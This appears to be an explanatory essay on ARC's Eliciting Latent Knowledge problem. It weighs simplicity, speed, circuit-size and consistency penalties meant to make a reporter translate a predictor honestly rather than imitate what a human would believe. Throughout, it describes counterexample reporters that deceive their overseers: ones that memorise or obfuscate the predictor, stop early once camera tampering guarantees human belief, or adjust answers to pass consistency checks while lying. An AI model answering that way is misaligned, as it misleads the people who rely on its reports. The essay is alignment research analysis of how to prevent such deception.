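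Suppose a translator decides whether there is a diamond in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone changes what either variable represents, the answers become gibberish. The human simulator uses only the video, so it gives sensible-looking answers with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues propose exploiting this by adding a penalty that grows with

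log(number of predictors that the reporter works well with).

A reporter "works well" with a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predicted video. ARC calls this approach *specificity*.

This approach makes sense because someone who already knows the human's model can learn a lot about the predictor from a dictionary between that model and the predictor's. The reporter's parameters can therefore be used both to answer questions and to help describe the predictor. The predictor and the translator together might then need hardly more parameters than the predictor alone, and fewer than the predictor and the human simulator together.

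The accounting is simple if one measures everything in bits. There are 2ᴺ possible predictors with descriptions N bits long. If a reporter works with only one in 2ˢ of them, 2ᴺ⁻ˢ are left, so

reporter's size + log₂(number of compatible predictors) = reporter's size + N − s.

The predictor's full description length is the same for every reporter, so the penalty favors the reporter with the smallest net size, which is its own size minus the number of bits of the predictor's description that it fixes. Suppose for illustration that the human simulator takes 1 million bits and fixes almost none of the predictor's description, while the translator takes 10 million bits but fixes 9.5 million. The simulator's net size is then about 1 million bits and the translator's is 0.5 million, so the penalty favors the translator even though it is ten times larger.

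Nobody can count all the compatible predictors, so Christiano and colleagues estimate how hard it is to find a simple one. They define

L(θ) = how implausible the reporter's answers look with predictor θ + the size of θ.

Starting from the real predictor θ₀, training searches for an alternative θ′ that makes L as small as possible. The penalty is

L(θ₀) − L(θ′) + the reporter's size.

For a human simulator, the search should find a much simpler predictor that still yields plausible answers, so the gap between L(θ₀) and L(θ′) is wide. The gap is narrower for a translator, because a predictor that makes sense of the dictionary needs much of the structure the dictionary describes.

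This procedure has two flaws that a working version would have to fix. The simplest compatible predictor may be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting ever happens, because plausible answers are then easy to give. To exclude it, people would have to check conditional probabilities as well as individual answers, since such a predictor assigns far too low a probability to almost every event. A reporter could also reduce its penalty by making the search for alternatives too difficult. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter helps compress each step of the predictor's training.

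### A short description of a huge model

The breaker replies with a reporter that has memorised one particular predictor. Before answering, the reporter checks one randomly chosen detail of the predictor it is given. If the detail doesn't match, it outputs nonsense, and otherwise it simulates a human. It earns the highest possible reward for specificity because it works properly with exactly one predictor, and the check adds very little computation.

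A builder can answer that memorising the predictor takes a lot of space. If the predictor is 100 million bits, the memoriser takes 101 million. Subtracting the 100 million bits it fixes still leaves a net penalty of 1 million, so the translator wins. This depends on a bit of specificity counting exactly as much as a bit of size, and Christiano and colleagues say that the trade-off between them must be 1. If specificity counted for more, the penalty would favour the memoriser.

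The breaker then chooses a predictor with a very short description. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few lines, however many cells the grid has. Physics is similar, because all the atoms in a room obey the same laws. A predictor can have an enormous number of nodes and arrows but few parameters if it uses the same parameters over and over again. No reporter can fix more bits of a predictor than the predictor contains, so the translator loses the benefit of double duty:

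| Reporter | Size in bits | Net cost with a predictor of 100 million bits | Net cost with a predictor of 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 10 million | 0.5 million | At least 9.99 million |
| Human simulator | 1 million | About 1 million | About 1 million |
| Memorising simulator | 1 million plus the predictor | About 1 million | About 1 million |

The figures are again only illustrations. The breaker needs a translator with a longer description than the simulator and the predictor combined.

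Present-day networks are nothing like this, since they have billions of parameters or more. Christiano and colleagues think specificity has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say appears to be the typical case. So by their own account, the counterexample that rejects this penalty concerns an unusual predictor. Someone choosing a method for a real system would have good reason to keep the penalty.

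Two entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed a stronger penalty, which would apply to a reporter if one could easily turn it into a reporter that works with many predictors. This would catch the simple memoriser, because removing its check leaves an ordinary human simulator. The center's *ELK prize results* gives an obfuscated memoriser as a counterexample. This version is scrambled so thoroughly that adapting it is as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch. Cryptographers widely consider it plausible that one can scramble a program so that others can do little with it except run it.

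ARC thinks the scrambled reporter could still be simpler than honest translation, and that less extreme scrambling might be enough. This is consistent, but it requires training to find a program that is both deceptive and deliberately hard to modify. The proposed penalty would favour such a program over an unscrambled one, but that doesn't show gradient descent could find it.

### Where the people come from

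A predictor of our world can't be as short as the laws of physics, because it has to contain people. It needs a probability distribution over the world's possible starting states that gives high probability to the very special arrangements of atoms that make up people. Christiano and colleagues accept that this distribution is necessarily complex. They doubt that this makes the simplicity penalty work, since both reporters describe those people equally well, but they say the question "isn't completely settled".

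In the illustrative figures, suppose people add 1 million bits to the 10,000-bit predictor. Both reporters fix those bits, so both net penalties fall by 1 million, the simulator's to about zero and the translator's to about 9 million. The translator can match the simulator's net penalty only if it fixes about 9 million bits in the rest of the initial conditions that the simulator doesn't.

A translator might well make the predictor simpler to describe. A good predictor also has to model rooms, cameras, screens and drills, so it must store a lot of information about how atoms make them up. A translator's dictionary contains much of the same information. In the Game of Life, if the world already contains million-cell spaceships when the predictor starts forecasting, the predictor has to store their patterns to assign them a reasonable probability. The translator's list of patterns then saves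 almost as many bits in describing the predictor as the list takes to specify, which is what the builder wanted.

The breaker can avoid this by having the objects emerge from a simpler starting state. Active regions in ARC's example keep producing the five familiar objects, so the predictor could start from a random grid and apply the rules until they appear. Christiano and colleagues note that a predictor might similarly describe simple conditions from which people evolve, or a learning procedure that produces people from simpler data. They suggest handling such cases as *learned optimizers*, trained models that themselves carry out a search or a learning process.

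This works in the toy world, where the predictor sits outside the grid and can have as much computing power as the breaker likes, but it is far less convincing in ours. A predictor that had to simulate evolution atom by atom before forecasting a burglary would face the same problem as the computer in Christiano's earlier story, which simulates every atom, including its own. A practical predictor would have to start from something like the present, so it would need to store the results of all that history. This is a strong objection to the counterexample if the argument is restricted to predictors that people could build, though it doesn't establish that the translator's savings would be large enough.

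### A dictionary that fills itself in

If spaceships emerge from simple rules, a translator may not need to list their cells. It could instead contain instructions for finding them, such as "the pattern of 13 live cells that moves along a row or column". Christiano and colleagues suggest something similar for a predictor that models the world in terms of quarks. The reporter's description might specify only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A search would then look for a function of the predictor's variables that fits this description.

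A few facts may be enough to pick out diamonds, and everything else people know about diamonds would then confirm the match. The translator could therefore be smaller than the human simulator, which has to include all of those facts. The difference in size should be greatest when the predictor is very simple, which is when specificity fails. Christiano and colleagues think it plausible that, with both methods together, the predictor and translator could take up less space than the predictor and human simulator.

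But the recipe has to exclude the human simulator. A function that reports whether a *person would believe* there is a diamond can fit the facts about diamonds very well, so the search might return that function instead. The builder could let training learn a rule that excludes it, instead of designing one by hand, but ARC doesn't know whether a suitable rule exists. The search could also take a lot of computation, although the reporter might do it once in advance and reuse the finished dictionary for every question.

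## Speed penalties and the cost of simulating a human

A builder can also penalise the time a reporter takes to answer. A human simulator may have a short description, but it has to work out everything a person would conclude from the video before it can answer a question, while a direct translator might only have to look the answer up. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, or capping how much they can use.

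A speed penalty can influence training only if the reporter's parameters affect how long it runs on an input. In many ordinary networks they don't, because every input passes through the same layers. The builder needs a design that can stop early or skip steps. It also helps to calculate the amount of computation from the design and the input instead of timing it, so that gradient descent can use information about how a small change in the parameters would alter that amount.

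### Work the predictor has already done

The breaker again starts by enlarging the predictor. If the predictor's Bayes net has 10¹³ nodes, a translator may have to process a great many of them to answer almost any question. If the simulator always took the same time, it would be the faster reporter once the predictor was big enough, and the breaker would win the round.

But the simulator's time may grow too. It uses best-effort inference, and it gets better answers by working longer. Suppose the predictor has searched a huge number of software flaws to find the one that a sequence of commands exploits. The translator can read off the result, while a simulator that has only the commands and the video must repeat the search. A bigger predictor can complete longer searches, so the work the translator avoids may grow along with the work of translation. ARC thought this might give the honest translator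 a lasting advantage.

A speed penalty works against the simulator only if the simulator has to compute the owner's beliefs from scratch. A predictor that forecasts how the owner will react to the video may already have computed what the owner will believe. A reporter could read that off with as little computation as the diamond's location, and a penalty on the reporter's running time would not prevent this. Weight sharing is therefore a more serious problem for this penalty than ARC's main discussion suggests.

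In ARC's Game of Life example, the translator's size and running time both grow in proportion to the pattern. ARC assumes that people's observations get coarser as the objects get larger, and that the running time of human inference therefore grows more slowly. This doesn't account for how slow human inference is to begin with. In ARC's pseudocode, the simulator goes through every history of objects that a person considers possible. At each step an active region can carry on as before, emit a D or emit an E, so 100 steps allow at least 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, histories for a single region. Cleverer methods don't list every history, and the dispute is about how good those methods can be.

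### A training set that makes simulation slow

The breaker's better reply is that the training questions may not require any difficult inference. If exact inference in the human's net were feasible, it would take the same amount of computation regardless of the predictor's size, and enlarging the predictor would work after all.

Christiano and colleagues concede that exact inference is implausible, because the world is full of problems that take exponentially long to solve. Their extreme case is an encrypted message, where someone without the 128-bit key might need to try up to 2¹²⁸ keys, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But the simulator only has to match the labels in the training set, and encryption may not help the builder there. If the predictor can't break the code either, the translator has no answer to look up, and both reporters get the question wrong.

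ARC asks for training questions that are hard enough, and for which translation is a cost-effective way to save time. In practice the builder needs cases that meet four conditions:

- Somebody can label the case with certainty.
- The predictor solves the hard problem, because the solution improves its forecast.
- A reporter that has only the actions and the video needs a lot of computation to solve it.
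- No cheaper trick saves as much time as translation does.

The second and third conditions are not easy to meet together, because the simulator has access to the video that the predictor forecasts. Any fact the video plainly shows is available to both reporters.

For example, an operator could make the vault's computer run a long program that outputs two bits. The first bit determines whether a robotic arm, out of the camera's view, puts the diamond in the left or right drawer. A lamp in front of the camera lights up if the two bits differ. A predictor that runs the program can forecast whether the lamp lights up, and it also computes which drawer holds the diamond. The lamp alone doesn't reveal the drawer, so the simulator has to run the program again. Afterwards the operator opens the drawers and labels the case.

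Suppose the translator takes 10⁹ steps to answer any question, while the simulator takes 10⁶ steps for an easy one and 10¹² for one like this. If a fraction p of the training questions are hard, the translator is faster on average when

10⁹ < (1 − p) × 10⁶ + p × 10¹²,

which is true if p is more than about one in a thousand.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The breaker can propose a reporter that simulates a person on most questions but reads the program's output when someone asks about the drawers. This reporter would take little more than a million steps on average, and it would still miss a new kind of attack on the camera. To prevent this, the builder has to spread the hard cases over so many subjects that patching the simulator for each one takes more computation than translating everything.

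ARC didn't describe such a dataset but couldn't rule one out. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than any earlier one, and suggested that checking answers across many inputs could also make a simulator's task harder.

The builder might also hope that the most capable simulators, which imitate people taught by AI assistants, are slow. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged in its contest results that such a simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might answer every question correctly. But a builder who relies on slowness has to explain why the simulator is slow and how to make its slowness matter for predicting the training labels.

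In this round the breaker has the more realistic premise. A developer would get easy questions by default, since the simplest training set consists of clumsy tampering. The builder has to make an extra effort to collect harder questions. That is a practical obstacle, which is much less discouraging than a proof that no suitable data could exist.

### Settling for a reporter that knows how to translate

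To read the program's output, the patched simulator must be able to decode the predictor's representation of it, so it contains a small piece of the direct translator. This suggests a more modest goal, in which honesty is merely a *useful* strategy, and Christiano and colleagues say they would be happy with that. The fastest reporter might then use direct translation as one of several methods, even if it sometimes answered dishonestly.

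If a builder knew the reporter's other tricks in advance, they could search for a translator that scores well when combined with those tricks, then remove the tricks and keep the translator. Since nobody will know them, ARC suggests using imitative generalization, in which gradient descent finds information for people to use. People with AI assistants would play the training game themselves, trying to answer correctly with as little computation as possible. Training would supply whatever information helps them most, which might include a dictionary for the predictor. Afterwards, someone would ask the same people to use that dictionary to give true answers instead of fast ones.

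This requires imitative generalization to find such tricks at least as well as ordinary training does. ARC thought it might do better, because people have sensible expectations about the world, but it could be less efficient, because the information has to be in a form that people can use. ARC thought there was a less than 50% chance of improving the penalties enough for this plan to work.

### Reading the predictor early

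Another penalty depends on which of the predictor's results a reporter uses. The predictor computes the finished video last, and in ARC's terms the video is "downstream" of the earlier results that led to it. It is suspicious if a reporter needs the video to say where the diamond is, since an honest reporter could use those earlier results.

The builder lets the reporter choose what to read and charges it for

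the work of computing everything it reads + the reporter's own work.

Without the second term, the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which take almost no computation to obtain, and then redo all the predictor's work itself. In ARC's pseudocode, the reporter receives the random numbers behind the predictor's forecast and has to recompute whatever else it needs. Later results automatically take more computation because the reporter must compute the earlier ones first.

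Suppose the predictor works through an hour of events in order, using one unit of computation per minute of events. A robber puts up a fake screen and takes the diamond at minute 10, and the screen rips at minute 50. When asked whether the diamond is still in the room, the translator can answer "no" after 10 units. The human simulator's answer depends on whether the owner will ever notice the theft, so it has to read to minute 50. If the screen held, the simulator would have to read all 60 minutes.

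The builder's advantage here comes from assuming that the predictor computes events in the order they happen. A network that computes all the frames together has no early stage containing only the first ten minutes, so the speed penalty would help the builder much less.

### A robber who starts with the camera

In the breaker's counterexample, the robber tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. The timeline might look like this:

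1. At minute 5, the robber makes the camera replay old footage of the diamond. The robber is very competent, and nobody watching will ever get a clue.
2. For the next half hour, the robber waits, intending to steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft.
3. At minute 40, the robber leaves with the diamond.
4. At minute 60, the video ends, still showing the diamond on its pedestal.

At minute 5, it is clear that the owner won't believe there was a theft, even though it is still unclear whether there will be one.

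When each further minute of prediction is very expensive, it pays for a reporter to keep looking for a reason to stop. It might use a quick, rough simulation to check whether the answer is already certain. The builder wants it to stop when it has good reason to think that the diamond will be in the room. But it can often stop sooner if it also accepts a reason to think that a person will *believe* the diamond is in the room. Asked about the diamond at minute 40, the reporters would do this:

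| Reporter | Stops at minute | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 40 | No |
| Simulator that reads the whole video | 60 | Yes |
| Reporter that accepts either reason | 5 | Yes |

A speed penalty is smallest for the reporter that gives the wrong answer soonest. Contest entries that limited which activations a reporter could read had almost the same problem.

Christiano and colleagues say that training can produce this reporter if the shortcut "ever helps on the training set". Thefts don't make it help. If a person who knows about the replayed footage labels a theft, the label is "no" and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If nobody knows, the label is wrong, and ARC assumes that the data contain no wrong labels. The shortcut therefore saves time without causing errors only when the camera is disabled early and the diamond stays where it is, perhaps because the robber loses their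 nerve or the replay is an innocent fault.

Let q be the fraction of training cases like this, Δ the computation saved in each, and r the fraction in which a theft follows early tampering and carries the correct label. If a wrong answer adds 1 to the error and λ is the weight of the speed penalty, the shortcut lowers the total loss when

λ × q × Δ > r.

Suppose λ × Δ is 0.01 and q is one in a thousand. The shortcut then loses as long as r exceeds one in 100,000. A builder could achieve that by staging one theft for every hundred harmless cases, or slightly more often to be safe.

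The breaker can make the shortcut subtler. ARC notes that the reporter could answer "yes" as soon as it finds that a person is very unlikely to be very confident that the diamond is gone. People train the reporter only on questions they are sure about, so if nobody could be sure of a theft, any label in the data must be "yes". Staged thefts don't penalise this version, because the people who stage them are sure that the diamond is gone.

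Strict labelling would make this version less useful. If people would never have found out about a theft, they have little reason to be certain that none took place, except that thefts are rare. A careful labeller would leave such cases out, so the subtler shortcut would have few chances to save time in training. It might still save a little, which is enough for the worst-case standard, but a shortcut that rarely helps may not justify the extra parameters needed to learn it.

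Christiano and colleagues point out that the vault's own AI might tamper early, because early tampering makes the bad reporter say the diamond is safe. Even if early tampering were very rare in the training data, the AI's search over plans could make it common in use. The counterexample is therefore stronger than its frequency in training suggests, provided that training produces the shortcut at all.

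### What counts as fast

A *speed prior* treats fast programs as more likely than slow ones before seeing any data. (A commenter on the review *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* objected that the name already belonged to a specific proposal from 2000.) In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was more sceptical of speed priors than ARC was.

Hubinger grants that the translator has a real advantage in any finite case, because no reporter can do perfect inference and the translator can reuse the predictor's work. But the time it saves has to outweigh the penalty for its longer description, and it has to score better than every other possible reporter as well as the human simulator. If the speed penalty is strong enough, the best-scoring reporter is a lookup table, which stores all the training answers and is useless for anything else. To exclude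 it, the builder has to penalise size too, but the translator may also be very large.

With the figures from the drawer example, the simulator takes about 10 billion steps on average if one training question in a hundred is hard. Suppose the builder minimises size + λ × steps.

| Reporter | Size in bits | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 1 billion | 10 |
| Direct translator | 10 million | 1 billion |
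| Human simulator | 1 million | 10 billion |

The translator scores best if λ is between about 0.001 and 0.99. Below that range the simulator scores best, and above it the lookup table does. If the translator were longer than a billion bits, no value of λ would make it score best, because the table would be both smaller and faster.

This confirms Hubinger's point for the worst case, in which the translator can be as large as the breaker likes. In less extreme cases the builder has a wide range of settings, and can widen it by collecting more data to make the table larger. The patched simulator is a bigger problem because it needs only slightly more than a million bits and a million steps, so it would beat the translator at every setting. The choice of training questions therefore matters more than the exact strength of the penalty.

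Hubinger also worries that fast programs generalise badly. For example, a program might be trained to predict how balls bounce around in a box, using examples in which each ball hits only its close neighbours. The simplest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, while a faster one checks only neighbours and fails as soon as the balls mix. A reporter under a speed penalty might likewise look for the diamond only in places where it appeared during training. Hubinger acknowledges that more varied examples would help.

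Some of Hubinger's other objections matter less for ELK. One concerns *double descent*, a pattern in which larger networks first do better on new data, then worse around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then better again. A builder who chose the smallest network that fits would end up near the worst point. A commenter replied that these experiments vary a network's width, which hardly affects its speed, and Hubinger notes that networks of very different depths can perform equally well. ARC's penalty also applies only to the reporter, not the predictor. His observation that simple theories predict modern physics better than fast ones do matters less for the same reason, since a slow, simple predictor can still have a fast reporter.

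A further objection, which is harder to avoid, is that a speed penalty could still favor the human simulator if the reporter runs its own search for a method of answering. The penalty rewards finishing the *search* quickly, and a quick search will tend to find methods that are easy to specify, even though a faster method exists. Hubinger adds that a size penalty may have a similar problem.

Which of two programs is faster can depend on the machine that runs them, so a builder who claims that honesty is faster has to specify the kind of machine. The 2022 review gives a task that takes a number of steps proportional to N log N on a simple theoretical computer with one tape, but proportional to N on one with two tapes. Converting a program into a circuit of logic gates may require as many gates as the square of the program's steps. A translator that takes a million steps could therefore need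 up to 10¹² gates, while a simulator that takes a billion steps might convert much more efficiently and need fewer.

### Counting gates

Hubinger considered circuit size the most promising measure. Each gate in a circuit operates once per input, so the number of gates measures both how long the circuit's description is and how much work it does. This removes the need to choose a weight λ between the two, and a large lookup table is penalized because it needs many gates. But he had no strong argument that the balance between size and speed would be right for ELK.

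The *circuit distillation prior*, proposed in March 2022, added a version of ARC's penalty on reporters that work with many predictors. A reporter scores better if the real predictor would be a likely random draw from all the predictors that give the right training answers when paired with that reporter. Smaller circuits are more likely to be drawn.

The new rule repairs a flaw in ARC's version. A bad reporter could check only the predictor's size and output nonsense if it is smaller than expected. Because no smaller predictor would work with this reporter, it would score as well under ARC's formula as if it had memorised the whole predictor. The trick gains nothing under the new rule. If there are 2ᴺ possible predictors of the right size, the reporter works with all of them, and the chance of drawing the real one is still 1 in 2ᴺ.

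A translator works only with something close to the full predictor, while a simulator that borrows its model of people needs just that part. Counting gates, the translator therefore wins if, approximately,

translator < simulator + everything in the predictor except its model of people.

This answers much of ARC's counterexample about predictors with short descriptions. A model of physics may fit on a page, but a circuit that applies its laws to every atom needs gates for every atom. If the predictor has 10¹³ gates and translation takes 0.1% as many, the translator needs only 10¹⁰ and wins easily, unless nearly all of the predictor is a model of people. The breaker now has to argue that translation can take more work than prediction. This is possible because an honest answer may require calculations the predictor never did, but it is a much stranger premise for a question as simple as where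 the diamond is.

Memorising the predictor doesn't help the simulator either. ARC's memoriser needs only a quick spot check, but a circuit that might have to look at any of the predictor's N gates needs connections to all of them, which takes roughly N gates. The simulator could still avoid this with a small test that only the real predictor can pass, perhaps one that checks the results of a few calculations that depend on all the rest. The proposal couldn't rule out such a test, but the translator would still gain an advantage equal to the test's size.

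This is the most substantial theoretical improvement anyone made to ARC's speed and size penalties in the months after the report, but it is much less clear that anyone could use it. In a later forum discussion, a critic pointed out that deep learning adjusts the parameters of one circuit with a fixed structure and running time, rather than searching over circuits of different sizes. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* likewise warns that its arguments may not carry over directly to neural networks.

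The review gives another reason to doubt that training could enforce such a rule exactly. If a conjecture in computer science holds, an efficient method for always finding the smallest circuit for a task would make ordinary secret-key encryption impossible. A builder who used encryption to make simulation slow could hardly also assume that training is such a method. Training that only came close to the smallest circuit would avoid the contradiction, but the builder would then have to show that an approximation is good enough.

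A commenter on the review cited research suggesting that gradient descent already favours shallow computations in deep networks, and recommended studying that tendency before trying to add a new one. The tendency could help the builder, because a simulator has to do its reasoning after the predictor has finished the video, while a translator can start from results in the middle of the network. It wouldn't help if the predictor also stored the owner's beliefs in the middle of the network.

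Much of the later work applied speed penalties to a different problem, a trained AI that pretends to share its developers' goals. *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!* (2022), written under Hubinger's guidance, argues that penalising computation during training disfavours such an AI. The usual reasoning is that a deceptive AI has to work out why it should do the task as well as how to do it. Hubinger replies that an AI with a memory could work out the reason once and store it.

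The argument doesn't transfer easily to human simulators, which needn't have goals to hide. A commenter on *The speed simplicity prior is probably anti deceptive* (2022) described an AI that learns to guard diamonds, discovers that people judge it through cameras, and fools the cameras when it gets the chance. The commenter couldn't think of a speed prior that would give real assurance against this.

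## Consistency checks and reporters that learn to pass them

A speed penalty favours honesty only if a human simulator needs a lot of computation, and ordinary training questions may not require much. Christiano and colleagues thought that comparing a reporter's answers across many inputs might require more. The human simulator handles each input separately, giving the answer a person would find most convincing, and does nothing to keep its answers to different inputs consistent.

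Suppose that in two almost identical plans for the vault, a robber takes the diamond behind a fake screen, but the screen rips on camera in only one. The direct translator reports both thefts. The simulator reports the theft with the visible rip and denies the other. Each of the simulator's answers looks reasonable alone, but someone who compares them may wonder why such a small change in the plan should have saved the diamond.

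The builder can turn this comparison into a penalty. The training process runs the predictor on many inputs, asks the reporter the same question each time, and counts how often it gives each answer. A person then judges how plausible the overall pattern of answers is, and less plausible patterns receive a larger penalty.

Trainers could pick the patterns to check at random, but ARC suggests concentrating on those that the reporter is likely to get wrong.

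### Questioning the provers separately

Detectives question suspects in separate rooms for much the same reason. Christiano and colleagues point to a version of this idea in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require. A weak computer, the verifier, questions a far more powerful one, the prover, which may give false answers. A single prover can compute the most convincing reply using polynomial memory, an amount that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It can therefore convince the verifier only of claims that a computer with that much memory could check itself.

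When two provers can't communicate, neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. They need one story that stays consistent under every combination of questions, and in general they can't find a false one even in exponential time. Honesty is therefore their best strategy for a much wider range of problems.

A reporter is in a similar position if it doesn't know which other inputs the trainers will compare with the current one. But the result about provers depends on a verifier whose procedure is designed so that any false story will probably fail. Nobody has such a procedure for questions about diamonds and cameras, so the analogy gives the builder a reason to look for one but doesn't show that one exists.

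### Two explanations for a diamond that looks safe

ARC's worked example concerns a robber who will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Over some range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time. (ARC admits that 1% is far too high for random actions, but a smaller number wouldn't change the argument.)

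Some plans have an innocuous-looking property X. For example, they might repeatedly read one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and is a first step towards corrupting the camera's picture. People can notice X, perhaps with a lot of work, but don't know that it matters, so they still give tampering and a successful defence a 1% chance each. The predictor accounts for the trick and assigns 49% to tampering and 1% to a successful defence, so it predicts about a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe.

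The simulator takes only the predicted video from the predictor and gets its explanation from the human model. If people treat tampering and defence as independent, they reason as follows:

P(looks safe) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

P(tampering | looks safe) = 1% / 1.99% ≈ 50%

The calculation for a successful defence is the same. Since the diamond looks safe in half of the predicted videos, the simulator gives each explanation a probability of

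50% × 50% = 25%.

If the simulator's two events were independent, both would happen in 25% × 25%, or about 6%, of cases. But people expect them to coincide only once in 10,000 cases, which is about 0.5% of the cases where the diamond looks safe. Multiplying by the 50% chance that it looks safe gives 0.25%. (Christiano and colleagues print 0.5%, apparently without this last multiplication, but the gap from 6% is enormous either way.)

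| Reporter | Tampering | Successful defence | Both | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | About 0.5% | About 0.5% |
| Human simulator | 25% | 25% | About 0.25% | About 6% |

The simulator's answers have this pattern because one explanation makes the other unnecessary. Once a person knows that the vault tampered with the camera, they no longer need a successful defence to explain why the diamond looks safe, and the chance of one falls from 25% back to 1%. Among 1,000 plans with property X, the simulator would report both events two or three times, compared with about 60 if the events were independent, and this shortfall can't be detected from any single answer.

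The pattern reverses when people overestimate how often the diamond will look safe. Suppose they give each event a 30% chance, while the predictor's estimate of how often the diamond will look safe is only 2%. The simulator then gives each event a probability of about 1.2% and both together about 0.35%, which is 25 times what independence would imply. Trainers can run the reporter on random inputs to find out which way people are wrong, then penalise a correlation in the direction they would expect from a simulator.

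This check works only where people and the predictor disagree about what the camera will show. If AI assistants teach people that plans with property X make the diamond look safe half the time, a simulator of those people need not produce the strange correlation, even though the people could still be wrong about *why* the diamond looks safe. ARC's builder also wants to improve people's forecasts, and if that strategy succeeded, this check would work in fewer cases.

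### When the honest reporter looks worse

In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues claim that the simulator always shows a larger negative correlation than the translator when people underestimate how often the diamond looks safe. A forum reader noticed that this can't be true in general, because the simulator's correlation depends on people's beliefs and on the probability the predictor assigns to the diamond looking safe, but not on whether the predictor predicts that tampering and defence tend to occur together.

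Suppose the vault has the resources to tamper or to defend but never both, and that X makes each 25% likely. The honest translator reports 25% for tampering, 25% for defending and 0% for both. The simulator reports 25%, 25% and 0.25%, so the penalty is slightly larger for the translator.

A respondent in the discussion agreed that such cases exist, for instance when somebody in the environment wants the penalty to go wrong, but argued that they should be rare. The respondent reasoned that correlations should be more negative than people expect about as often as they are more positive, so the surprises should roughly cancel over many checks, and this satisfied the reader.

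The cancellation depends on how the trainers choose the plans. The vault's search picks plans because the diamond looks safe, and this selection alone creates a negative correlation between tampering and a successful defence. With the predictor's figures, tampering occurs in about 99% of the selected cases and a successful defence in 2%, but both occur together in only 1%, half of what independence would imply. Trainers should therefore run this check on plans that the search hasn't filtered.

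### Passing without telling the truth

The breaker replies with a reporter that plays what ARC calls the "look consistent" game. This reporter defeats the penalty if two things are true:

1. Some dishonest way of answering passes the checks.
2. Finding those answers takes less computation than honest translation.

ARC's example itself supports the claim that cheating is possible. Let p be the chance of tampering and q the chance of a successful defence. The correlation check accepts any pair of independent events that makes the diamond look safe half the time, so the reporter needs only

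(1 − p) × (1 − q) ≈ 0.5.

The truth (p = 49%, q = 1%) and its reverse (p = 1%, q = 49%) both fit. A reporter that gives the reverse tells the owner that the vault is defending the diamond when it is really hacking the camera. People consider the two events equally likely beforehand, so no check based only on their beliefs about these events can distinguish the true story from the false one. Checks involving other facts could rule out this false story, but Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story would always pass, because otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. In practice, people also rely on preferences such as trusting simple theories that have worked before.

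ARC sketches a more general way a reporter might cheat. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for a property of the current input, such as X, that would make the simulator correlate two claims. It then adjusts its answers to push the correlation the other way, without changing what it says about the video. It repeats this for enough sets of claims that it gains more on the consistency checks than it loses by giving answers a person finds less natural.

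The loss can be considerable. The reporter could make the two events look independent by giving each a 29% chance and reporting both about 9% of the time. It would then report both in 17% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, while a person would expect both in 0.5%. A builder could add a check for that, and the reporter would need different answers to pass it.

The cheating reporter might score better than the translator, since it can exaggerate its corrections. An ideal penalty would be smallest for honest answers, but such a penalty is hard to design when people's beliefs contain systematic errors. ARC had very little idea whether this problem was fatal to the approach.

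Comparing several reporters doesn't avoid the difficulty. When entrants in the 2022 contest suggested selecting reporters that agree with one another, the Alignment Research Center answered that this helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training favours particular human simulators, those simulators will tend to agree too.

### The model in between

Cheating also has to take little computation. Most of that computation depends only on the human model, so it becomes negligible compared with translation if the predictor is large enough. But the reporter also has to determine in which direction people are wrong about X, and the current input alone isn't enough for that. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several other inputs with property X, which takes a great deal of computation.

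The breaker avoids this by assuming an intermediate model that is better than the human's but far smaller than the predictor. In ARC's example, the human model has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10¹² N. Where the intermediate model disagrees with people about what the camera will show, people are probably wrong, so the reporter can use the intermediate model to decide which way to make its corrections.

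The saving is easy to see if computation is proportional to size. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that translation takes 0.1% of the predictor's computation, or 10⁹ N, and that the cheating reporter needs to consult another model 1,000 times:

| Model consulted | Computation for 1,000 uses | Compared with translation |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate model of size 2N | 2,000 N | 500,000 times less |
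| Intermediate model of size 10⁶ N | 10⁹ N | The same |
| Full predictor | 10¹⁵ N | A million times more |

With these figures, the breaker can use any adequate model well below a million times the size of the human's, and it doesn't have to be as small as 2N.

The assumption is more plausible when plans that corrupt memory are common. A modest intermediate model could then learn from experience that the diamond looks safe unusually often after a certain kind of memory access, without understanding how the corruption works. The assumption is much less convincing for a rare and complicated property whose effects only the full predictor can foresee.

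If no adequate intermediate model exists, ARC's cheating strategy does worse than translation. The breaker can still try to make the reporter memorise the corrections during training, since the direction for a given X is a single bit that stays the same from one input to the next. That would work if the trainers kept checking the same few properties. But if each property is a combination of 50 yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations, and a table with one bit for each would be far too large for any reporter to store. A shorter rule for generating the table would itself amount to an intermediate model.

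To win this round, the builder therefore needs checks on so many properties that nothing requiring much less computation than the predictor can summarise where people go wrong. The trainers must also see enough inputs with each property to notice a correlation, which is difficult when the property is rare. Christiano and colleagues had no general method for designing such checks and would have relied on skilled people to devise them case by case. They also had no general definition of consistency that would tolerate people's mistakes without accepting whatever the reporter said.

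ARC called its own case against consistency checks "very far from watertight" and thought that some check might well give honest translation a large computational advantage. Its case against simplicity penalties was stronger, because there it could at least describe a predictor large enough to defeat them. Against consistency checks, the breaker has a general strategy and an assumption under which that strategy takes little computation, but ARC never specified the checks and the strategy precisely enough to confirm that cheating gets a low loss.

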